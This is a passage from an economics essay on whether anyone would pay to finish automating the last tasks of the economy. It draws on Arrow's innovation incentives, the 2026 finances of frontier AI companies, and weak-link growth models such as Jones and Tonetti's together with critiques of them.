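In the $9bn example, a newcomer has no partial version to protect, so the finished product could be worth the full $10bn to it. At a 50% chance of success, it would spend up to $5bn on development. If the last step also costs the newcomer $2bn, it would have up to $3bn left to catch up with what the incumbent learned for $9bn. That may be enough if it can hire the incumbent's staff or study its product, but a newcomer that had to repeat all the research would not enter the market.

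The incumbent also stays in business, and it can cut the price of its partial version until customers will pay the newcomer only for the difference between the two products. In Arrow's example, the royalty is limited in the same way. It can't exceed $10, because producers would go back to the old method. In the worst case, the finished product earns the newcomer $3bn. With a one-in-two chance of success, that is worth $1.5bn, which doesn't cover the $2bn cost of the last step, so the newcomer stops for the same reason as the incumbent. It would need to expect at least $4bn from success to justify trying.

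*Product Innovation Incentives*, a reply to Arrow, shows that this competition can reverse the ranking for new products. In one of its models, a firm that would sell both the old and new products gains more from innovating than a newcomer would, provided the new product is better, as a finished version normally would be. So we can't assume that a newcomer will always have more to gain from finishing than the incumbent.

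A rival can still change the incumbent's decision without finishing the product. Arrow assumes that nobody else can invent, so his monopolist faces no such threat. Suppose instead that the company expects a rival to complete the product if it doesn't, which would cut the value of its partial version from $7bn to $1bn, and that finishing first would shut the rival out. The replacement effect almost disappears, because success now replaces a partial version worth only $1bn. Success therefore adds $9bn instead of $3bn. Half of $9bn is more than the $2bn cost, so the company goes on.

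### Copying, prizes and public money

Beating a rival pays only if the winner can keep its customers. Arrow noted that anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it at little or no cost, that using an invention reveals part of it, and that employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Patents give only partial protection. If imitation left the company that finished the product with only $3bn of the product's $10bn, a newcomer would expect to earn $1.5bn from spending $2bn, and nobody would finish the product.

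Copying can also encourage the final research. If imitators have already cut the partial version's earnings to $1bn but can't easily copy the finished product, the incumbent has $9bn to gain from finishing. Copying therefore deters the final research only when imitators can match the finished version quickly.

Innovators keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that they captured about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in American business outside farming after the Second World War. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, they start with about 7%, and that share shrinks as their advantage wears away. Customers get most of the rest through lower prices and better products.

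If the company in the example captured only 2.2% of the benefit from finishing, its extra $3bn of profit would correspond to a benefit of about $136bn for society. An even chance of that benefit is well worth $2bn to society, yet the company would still decline to spend it. The 2.2% is an average over many kinds of innovation, and a company whose product is hard to copy may keep far more. But even if it kept a quarter, the total benefit would be four times its profit.

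A public funder could therefore make the research worthwhile for the company. It could offer a prize of just over $1bn, which would bring the company's gain from success to $4bn, or a grant of just over $500m towards the research. On average the two would cost the same, because the funder would pay the prize only half the time. With a prize, however, the company must raise the full $2bn and bear the loss if it fails.

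In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how this limits the use of prizes. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps held competitions for new aircraft. Companies built prototypes with their own money, the winner got the production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, developing a new aircraft or missile cost between $500m and $2bn, which he thought no aircraft company could risk. The government had started to choose companies based on drawings and reimburse their development costs, so the competition ended before most of the work began.

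Arrow concluded that someone not seeking profit has to finance part of research, and he observed that governments, universities and private donors always had. Governments have also financed other unprofitable last steps, including rural electrification. But public funders need to notice that a step is missing and agree to pay for it. Meanwhile, companies that would all benefit from the step can wait for one another to act, as chipmakers and their suppliers did over the 450 mm wafer.

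### What frontier AI earns and costs

Like the company in the example, frontier AI companies sell partial versions of a technology they hope to take much further. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, now have large revenues but very different results.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $16.8bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 45% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9bn | profit of about $1.8bn |

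*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost $10.1bn in the second quarter and that its revenue is growing faster than its loss. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's first public share sale. The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

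Computing is the main expense. OpenAI had costs of $34bn in 2025 against revenue of about $13bn, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute (press reports, summarized by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Such totals include both serving current customers and training the next model. Only the training is spending on unfinished research, and a company that stopped it could look much more profitable.

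Anthropic's finances have improved quickly. At the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on data centre capacity, but in the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6bn and spent $5.6bn on that capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, also found that in the first half of the year the company's operations brought in about $3.45bn more than it spent, including capital spending.

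Anthropic's future bills are far larger. Tully counts $630bn in contracts for computing, 70% of which it can't cancel, and Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800bn. OpenAI has promised $750bn up to 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Radar Digital is a small technology site, so its figures deserve some caution.

Larger technology companies build most of the data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828bn on capital investments in 2026, and in the third quarter all of them except Microsoft spent more cash on these investments than their operations brought in. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links these results to a fall on 30 October that took more than $1tn off the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100, though a poor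 forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed.

Meta's free cash flow was still positive in the second quarter but 91% lower than a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. By late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3tn in spending commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026) divides Bloomberg's total into about $1.3tn of future leases and $1.9tn of other purchases. Alphabet has committed over $1tn, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800bn, some of it in leases that run for 30 years. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow again until 2028.

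The $3tn includes some spending that isn't for AI, such as some of Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. It also leaves out existing leases and debts. In August, Morgan Stanley estimated that a different group of seven companies had about $3tn in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, on top of $770bn in debts and leases that do (Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026)).

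### The case that the money runs out first

A company may stop because the next step isn't worth its cost, or because it can't raise the money for a worthwhile step. The second danger is more immediate in frontier AI. Arrow thought that a large corporation could partly insure itself by running many research projects, each small compared with its net revenue. OpenAI's research spending is large compared with its revenue. Even Microsoft, which took in almost $183bn from its operations in its latest financial year, expects to invest about $170bn in 2026.

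The companies also depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1tn of the roughly $2tn in orders booked by the main cloud providers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If investors stopped funding the two developers, the providers would lose about half of those orders. Some providers have borrowed to build the capacity to fill them. They would probably build less for everyone else, too. Slower growth in compute would also matter for economic theories of full automation. Restrepo's model, for example, assumes that compute keeps growing.

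*Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the required revenue will be about $2tn a year by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together are now earning at a rate of about $107bn a year. To reach $2tn by themselves, they would have to double their revenue every year until the end of 2030. They are currently growing much faster than that, and other companies will earn part of the total, so the target could be met, but only with several more years of exceptional growth.

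OpenAI's finances show some signs of strain. In October it gave its annualised revenue as about $50bn, $20bn less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore. Radar Digital reports that the company expects to use up $45bn of cash in 2026 and has cut its fundraising target to $20bn. At that rate, $20bn would last less than six months. In November the company was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25tn and had put off any public listing until 2027 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)).

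The size of the commitments is weaker evidence of a halt than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1tn on AI infrastructure since 2023. That money is already spent, so it doesn't count under the continuation rule. Payments under contracts that a company can't cancel don't count either. Anthropic owes about $441bn whether or not it uses the capacity, so the cost of using some of it for research is what that capacity could have earned from customers or other tenants. Such contracts make bankruptcy more likely, but they lower the added cost of the next training run. If a developer did fail, the data centres and probably the models would pass to new owners, who might have paid much less for them. That could delay the research by several years without ending it.

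### Revenue, investors and states

Anthropic's results show that a developer can already cover its running costs by selling partial products. This is good evidence that developers will be able to pay for the final research, but not that they will want to. The company in the example could easily pay $2bn out of its $7bn, but it still does better to keep the money.

The same could happen over a series of models. Suppose the first costs $5bn to develop and adds $20bn of profit, and with each new model the cost triples while the added profit doubles. The first four would all pay for themselves and leave the developer $100bn ahead. The fifth would cost $405bn and add $320bn, so the developer would be right to stop.

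AI developers continue their research partly because their current products lose value quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to unpopular models of its own and an impressive one from OpenAI. In February the analyst Brent Thill told Fortune (2026) that "we're in a game of leapfrog now". By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company has reasons to tell investors such a story, but if it is even roughly right, the partial version is worth far less without further research, which is the condition under which the company in the example continues its research.

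Competition pushes developers to fund the final research only while a rival might win. A merger, a shared shortage of money or an agreement to slow down would weaken that pressure, and each developer could then keep selling the version it had. The pressure is also weaker for steps that few customers would notice. A developer is unlikely to lose its market because its product can't identify one manufacturer's spare parts, though it can if it falls behind at writing software.

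Investors may also be willing to pay in advance for the finished technology. Anthropic sold shares in November at $83 each, raising more than $81.3bn at a valuation of about $1.5tn (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026)). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at over $2tn (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026)). Even the offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue and 200 times its adjusted operating profit, more than investors would pay for the present business alone.

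But we can't tell from the share price which future investors expect. They may expect machines that do all human work, or just many more customers for something like the current models. In the second case, a high share price would let the company fund the final research but give it no particular reason to. Anthropic would also have only about $212bn after the sale, including the $131bn that Mowshowitz says it already had. That is less than half of what it owes under contracts it can't cancel.

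Nordhaus's work gives another reason for caution about valuations. Technology companies gained roughly $6tn in value between 1995 and 2000. He found that, on plausible assumptions about growth, this gain made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the benefits they created, but he estimated that innovators in general keep 2.2%. AI could transform the economy and still disappoint its investors if competition passes most of the benefit to customers. Investors who expected that would stop funding it before the last stages, however valuable those stages were to everyone else.

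States have motives that don't depend on profit. A government that fears a rival state will gain a military advantage weighs the cost of finishing against what it would lose by coming second, as a threatened company does. In the example, only $500m would be needed to change the decision. Arrow listed aeronautics among the fields where public money had long been important. Cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays whatever development costs plus a fee, exist because private firms won't bear the risk of those costs.

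A state could therefore fund frontier research through a financial crisis, but replacing all the private money would be difficult. The five companies' planned investment for 2026 is approaching what the United States spends on defence, about $1tn this financial year. A government would more likely pay for research that served its own purposes. It might well want AI that can plan operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's software, but it would have no strategic reason to automate ingredient checks in a small bakery.

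## How a few unfinished tasks can limit the whole economy

If nobody pays to automate ingredient checks in small bakeries, bakers will keep doing them, and this will hardly affect the rest of the economy. But an economy has many thousands of such unautomated tasks, and some may be essential to everything else. An essential task becomes a weak link when its low output limits the output of the whole economy, however productive the other tasks become.

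### The O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in record cold and leaked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who writes that the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model.

Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and each worker preserves some fraction q of its value, where 1 means perfect work. In Kremer's model, output is proportional to

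q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀.

If all ten workers score 0.99, the product keeps about 90% of its value. If one of them scores only 0.5, it keeps 46%, and perfecting the work of the other nine would raise that only to 50%. Hiring more careless workers doesn't make up for the lack of a careful one.

Improving a task is also worth more when the other tasks go well. Raising the weak worker from 0.5 to 0.6 adds nine percentage points if the other nine score 0.99, but little more than one if they score 0.8. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, automating some tasks can raise workers' income because it increases the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together, so adoption can pause for a long time even while the machines improve smoothly.

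*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses complementary tasks to study the growth of a whole economy. It treats AI as the latest form of an automation process that is at least 200 years old. Machines gradually take over more tasks, at a pace the model assumes, and the tasks left to people can hold back growth. But growth can become explosive if machines take over all the work of producing both goods and new ideas. The paper leaves open how fast machines take over tasks in practice and how much the remaining tasks would hold back growth.

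### What unlimited productivity is worth

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) have tried to answer both questions with American data in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the latest version as a working paper on 23 November 2026. Unless another date is given, the figures below come from Version 0.4, dated 29 March, which carries the warning that "the numbers may change".

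Jones and Tonetti write total output as

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is that task's importance, and Z is a productivity term that applies to everything. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is set below 1. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes.

The formula is simplest at σ = 0.5, where it works like the average speed of a journey. Suppose a 100-minute drive includes 2 minutes on a motorway. If the car covered the motorway stretch instantly, the drive would still take 98 minutes, so its average speed would rise by only about 2%. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so making all of its tasks infinitely productive would likewise raise GDP by about 2%.

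The general result takes two steps. In competitive markets, each group of tasks has the same share of total costs as it has of the sum inside the brackets. Let s be the cost share of the tasks that become infinitely productive. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as the output of those tasks goes to infinity, their part of the sum shrinks to zero. A fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

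new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, the kind a person could do remotely on a computer, so s is one-third. At their preferred value of σ = 0.3, unlimited productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by about 19% (they report 18% because of rounding).

The same formula gives very different answers for other values of σ. The table shows new output as a multiple of the old.

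| Cost share of the infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One-half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, an economy with unlimited productivity in 95% of its work is less than four times as rich as before. If σ is 0.75, it is 8,000 times as rich, and the remaining 5% hardly seems like a problem. At σ = 1, the remaining tasks no longer limit output, which becomes infinite. How much a small remainder matters therefore depends mostly on σ.

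Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence for a low σ. First, most published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between about 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so substitution between the tasks themselves should be harder still. Second, the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3%, even though a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper.

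This is good evidence about calculation, storage and other things computers already did, but weaker evidence about AI that might do different kinds of work, because the value of more computing depends on what computers can do with it.

The more recent figures seem to assume an even lower σ. Conversable Economist cites Jones's calculation that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which is the table's result at σ = 0.2. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) quotes two more results from the working paper. A tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, but a tenfold loss in the same tasks cuts output by 68% on impact. The 68% loss also matches σ = 0.2. It would be about 39% at σ = 0.3 and about 8% at σ = 0.5.

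The 68% figure applies to a task that breaks down after everything else has come to depend on it. If nobody automates a task, however, people continue to do it as well as before, and the economy loses the growth that automating it would have brought.

The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. In the earlier example of think-pieces and buildings, output doubled when writing became free because the writers became builders. With σ = 0 and half of all costs in writing, the formula gives no gain because it keeps the number of builders fixed. If everyone who now does cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks, and did them as well as the people already there, GDP could rise by 78% instead of 19%. The 78% figure is an upper limit, since extra workers become less useful as more of them move into the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let workers move, so these one-off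 examples exaggerate how much weak links limit output.

### What a halt in 1950 would have cost

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had stopped taking over new tasks in 1950 but kept improving at the ones they already did. They estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and capital can't account for. It actually grew by 1.2% a year, but would have grown by only about 0.2% if machines had taken over no new tasks.

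One estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. On that estimate, Baumol's cost disease would have cut capital's share of income almost to zero if machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950. The share instead rose to 42% because machines kept taking on new tasks.

To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

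Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half as fast, the 3.6-point advantage of machines would shrink to 0.1 points, and the case that automation drove most growth would no longer hold. The share of growth lost also depends on σ. It is at least 57% if σ is 0.1, and 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The estimates have also changed between versions. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February 2026 talk, Balsinde reported that machines had improved 5 points a year faster than people and that automation explained about half of past growth.

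The exercise is still the closest thing to a historical estimate of what the economy would lose if automation stopped short. It can't be used to judge how likely a halt is, because it assumes that no further automation takes place. It also assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly, although Jones and Tonetti accept that research effort would presumably have gone elsewhere.

### How ideas speed up automation

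To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for new ideas:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ.

Q is the stock of ideas so far, R is spending on research, and q is the general productivity of research. λ is set to 1, so doubling the spending doubles the number of new ideas. φ is set to −2, so ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Once the stock has doubled, research spending has to be eight times as large to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate.

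Ideas make both workers and machines more productive, but machines gain far more. In the calibration based on private business as a whole, doubling the stock of ideas makes workers about 1.4 times as productive and machines nearly 18 times as productive. A fixed share of output goes to research, so when better machines raise output, they also increase research, which leads to still better machines.

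What happens in the long run depends on how good machines can become at the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases.

If machines can never do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the paper assumes is 0.5% a year. The cost disease then pushes machines' share of income towards zero. The paper's examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades are rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

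If machines have some ability at every task, they eventually do all of them, because wages rise until even a machine that does a task badly is cheaper than a person. Production then needs no people, and since machines can help produce more and better machines, growth explodes.

The remaining case lies between these two. People always do something, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth may then settle at a steady rate or explode, depending on how strongly ideas and investment reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti measure that strength with a number, Φ, which is roughly

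Φ ≈ (growth in workers' productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of output.

Growth settles to a steady rate if this number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. For private business, the full calculation gives 0.95 and long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A result of 0.95 is extremely close to 1, given that the automation rate comes from a chatbot's judgements. A slightly higher automation rate would change the long-run result from steady growth to an explosion, but would make much less difference to the next few decades.

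### Two calibrations and a late warning

The first calibration assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady 2% growth. The second assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

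Infinite income means only that growth in the equations accelerates without limit. In reality, something the model omits, such as land or energy, would constrain growth first.

The slides from Jones's May 2026 talk contain revised simulations. Growth in the slow scenario is about a tenth of a percentage point higher at each marked date. In the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040. The revision changes the speed of the fast scenario considerably, but the general pattern is still slow acceleration followed by a much larger change.

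The most important result for the argument about last stages comes from the slow calibration. For about 75 years, the economy in which people must always do 3% of the tasks grows almost exactly like the one in which machines eventually do every task. After that, growth in the fully automated economy heads towards an explosion, while growth in the other moves towards 0.5%.

The paths look alike because machines have plenty of other tasks to take over before they reach the ones they can never do. At the historical rate, the human share of tasks would take more than a century to shrink from 19% to 3%. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the decline takes less time, but an economy heading for a permanent stall could still accelerate for most of this century, and growth figures would show almost no sign of the stall beforehand.

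So decades of steady automation wouldn't prove that the last tasks will be automated, and slow growth today wouldn't be evidence that they won't be. We would learn more by checking whether machines make any progress on the hardest tasks, because a machine that is expensive and clumsy at a task could still take it over once wages rise, unlike one that can't do it at any price. In the fast calibration, the warning would come sooner because the paths have to separate before 2060.

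Other economists expect growth somewhere between the two calibrations. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. This baseline is close to where the fast calibration starts and far above anything the slow one reaches this century. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the journal version, available in the Chinese translation *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he adds that growth could then exceed 5% a year. According to a note with the translation, Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. Anthropic contacted him after he had finished the article.

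### From complements to substitutes

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines do each whole task. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021) studies complex tasks made up of smaller ones, and finds that automating the last of the smaller tasks can turn machines from complements to human work into substitutes for it.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who work eight hours a day. Each claim takes an hour to assess and an hour to approve, so the employees handle 400 claims a day. If machines take over the assessing, the same employees can approve 800. More machines would then add nothing, because nobody is free to approve the extra claims, but one more employee would add eight claims a day instead of four. The employees have become more valuable because people and machines are complements.

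Now suppose machines can also approve claims. Each extra machine can then handle claims by itself, and an extra employee is worth only the machine time they save. People and machines have become substitutes, even though this last improvement may have been no larger than the earlier ones.

Growiec's model has the same structure. The smaller tasks are complements, and people and machines are substitutes within any task that both can do. As long as one essential task needs people, better machines push workers' share of income towards 100%, and growth eventually stops unless the population grows or people become more productive. Once machines can do every task, workers' share falls towards zero and growth no longer depends on workers. Permanent stagnation therefore requires at least one essential task, existing or newly invented, that is complementary to all the others and that machines can never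 fully take over.

Evidence from partial automation can mislead us about full automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes in his slides that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. He attributes this to radiologists doing more than reading scans, so a machine that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over everything they do. We should expect radiologists' pay to rise partway through automation, whether or not machines eventually do the rest of the job.

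Growiec's own examples are less convincing. He contrasts Kodak, which employed 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which had a tiny staff when Facebook agreed to buy it for about $1bn in 2012. But Instagram never made cameras or film, so it replaced only part of what Kodak did. He also writes that Amazon beat the bookseller Borders by putting books in customers' hands "without any human input", but many people work in Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans. If anything, Amazon's example suggests that a company can transform an industry while leaving essential parts of the work unautomated.

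### McCluskey's objections

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, heard Jones speak and responded in July 2026. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. He accepts much of Jones's reasoning and thinks Jones's model would produce forecasts like his own if it used his assumptions.

One of his objections is that the model has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose this deliberately, and treat a new technology as a new way of doing an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They also point out that adding essential tasks could reduce output, since each would be another possible weak link. So a fixed list doesn't obviously make their forecasts too slow, and the forecasts could even be too fast if new products keep creating essential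 work for people.

McCluskey's objection to the automation rate is stronger. The slow calibration uses a rate of about 2% a year, taken from historical data that end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. He argues that about a decade ago AI began to move from systems built for one task to systems that can apply what they learn to many others, and that this change came too late to affect the data much. Historical machines had to be designed separately for each task, so the old rate is a poor guide to the new one if one general system can learn thousands of tasks.

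As evidence of faster progress, he cites a finding by the research organisation METR that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. He believes the pattern will extend to physical work, where he thinks robots mainly need more computing and data, along with fairly ordinary hardware engineering. He expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and machines to outperform people by then at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's hard examples are needed for economic growth.

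This goes well beyond the evidence. We can infer little from longer tasks on a computer about how soon a robot can rewire an old building, where every wall is different and mistakes can start a fire. Jones's slides cite the self-driving car as a warning, since more than 20 years have passed since the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 driverless race. McCluskey could fairly reply that the cars of 2005 had none of the general learning ability he describes. But his date for robots is still a forecast, and he says it accounts for nearly all of his disagreement with Jones about growth.

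McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is correct for human labour itself, because once no tasks need it, it can't hold the economy back, however essential those tasks once were. But he expects other limits after 2030, such as energy, and how much they hold the economy back would still depend on how well it can do without more of whatever is scarce.

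Finally, he thinks that people might keep doing dementia care and sport without slowing growth, because industry can expand without them. If so, Jones and Tonetti are wrong to treat every task as essential. Pascual Restrepo makes the same point more precisely by distinguishing bottleneck work from supplementary work.

### A costly remainder may still be worth finishing

When tasks are weak links, leaving a few of them unautomated can greatly limit the economy's output, but that doesn't mean nobody would pay to automate them. In Jones and Tonetti's first case, people keep doing the last tasks because machines can't do them at any price. This is an assumption about what technology can do, so the limit would remain even if automating those tasks were enormously profitable.

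In the model, research takes a fixed share of output, and each new idea improves machines at all the tasks they can do. No developer compares the cost of automating a particular task with the income it would bring. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model leaves out directed innovation, because researchers could concentrate on whichever tasks were holding back the rest.

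Developers would have a lot to gain from automating the remaining tasks. Suppose machines have unlimited productivity in 95% of the original work, and σ is 0.3. By the formula, automating one more percentage point of that work would raise output by about 10%, compared with 0.4% for the first percentage point. In an economy the size of today's United States, 10% is about $3tn a year. Even if developers kept only 2.2% of that gain, the share Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, they would earn $66bn a year.

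That percentage point might consist of hundreds of separate tasks, each with its own development cost. If there were 500 of equal value, each would earn its developer about $130m a year. That would easily pay for another $3.5m vision system, but not for a research programme that cost several billion dollars and solved only one task.

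## Why the remaining tasks become more valuable to automate

A research programme that loses money today may become profitable later. If a task is essential and machines keep improving at the other tasks, people will spend more and more on it, and the reward for automating it will grow. This is the main economic reply to the claim that the last stages never pay.

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's 2015 argument that when every input is essential, getting better at some tasks will almost always make the others more valuable. How much more valuable depends on how easily people can do without those other tasks.

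### A scarce task beside an abundant one

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, design and wiring, and starts with one unit of each. Machines then raise the amount of design to ten units, while the amount of wiring stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula for total output becomes

Y = 2DW / (D + W),

where D and W are the amounts of design and wiring. Output rises from 1 to 20/11, or about 1.82. At this value of σ, each task's share of spending is inversely proportional to its quantity, so wiring goes from half of all spending to ten-elevenths. Because the economy has also grown, spending on wiring is about 3.3 times what it was. The result is very different if the tasks are substitutes.

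| After design grows tenfold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (1 at the start) | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| Wiring's share of spending (50% at the start) | 91% | 24% |
| Spending on wiring, as a multiple of the start | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Spending on design, as a multiple of the start | 0.33 | 6.6 |
| Extra output from now doubling wiring | 83% | 21% |
| Extra output from now doubling design | 5% | 73% |

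Spending on wiring rises in both cases because each unit of wiring becomes more expensive. But a developer with a limited research budget has to choose which task to improve. Nearly all spending goes to wiring if the tasks are complements, but if they are substitutes, most of it goes to design, and the developer will do better to keep improving what machines already do well.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) gives the general theory of this choice. Innovators have an incentive to improve scarce things because they are expensive (the price effect), and abundant things because an invention can be used more widely (the market size effect). The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is stronger. If there is a tenth as much wiring as design and σ = 0.5, a unit of wiring costs 100 times as much as a unit of design, so the market for better wiring is ten times larger.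 At σ = 2, wiring costs only 3.2 times as much per unit, so its market is about a third the size of design's.

At σ = 0.5, a developer who could capture the same share of the gains in either market would therefore choose wiring unless a given percentage improvement cost more than ten times as much there as in design. If design became 100 times as abundant as wiring, the developer would choose wiring at up to 100 times the cost of the same improvement in design.

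The absolute reward has a limit, unlike this relative reward. Doubling the amount of wiring adds 0.33 units of output at the start and 1.52 after design has grown tenfold. It can't add more than 2, however abundant design becomes, because wiring limits the whole economy's output. Spending on wiring can also grow to at most four times its starting level. This ceiling is much higher when the remaining work starts as a smaller share of total spending. If that share is 5%, spending on the work could grow up to 400-fold at σ = 0.5, or 72-fold at σ = 0.3.

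If people never get better at the remaining work, a further step in automation could in principle cost more than it would ever earn. That is hard to imagine for a step that covers 5% of the whole economy's work, but quite possible for one that covers a single narrow task.

### Coey's case against the weak-link forecasts

Coey used this argument in March 2026 to explain why forecasts like Jones and Tonetti's don't persuade people who expect AI to transform the economy quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine's productivity at a task is the stock of ideas raised to a power, times a fixed number for that task. If machines start out 100 times less productive at wiring than at design, they stay that way even when wiring takes up nearly all the economy's spending. Coey instead expects "intense economic incentives" to direct research at such a bottleneck.

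The omission could greatly change the forecasts. In the two-task example, a research budget that can double one task adds 83% to output if spent on wiring but only 5% if spent on design. A model that spreads research evenly will therefore underestimate growth whenever researchers can choose their targets.

But moving researchers to a task helps only if they can make progress on it, and in Jones and Tonetti's slowest case they can make none on some tasks.

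Coey also suggests that better machines might make people faster at bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that people and machines never share a task. Allowing them to share tasks would speed up growth, but it would also make the remaining work less scarce and so weaken the incentive to automate it fully. Coey hasn't modeled any of these changes.

### Machines that learn from the work they will replace

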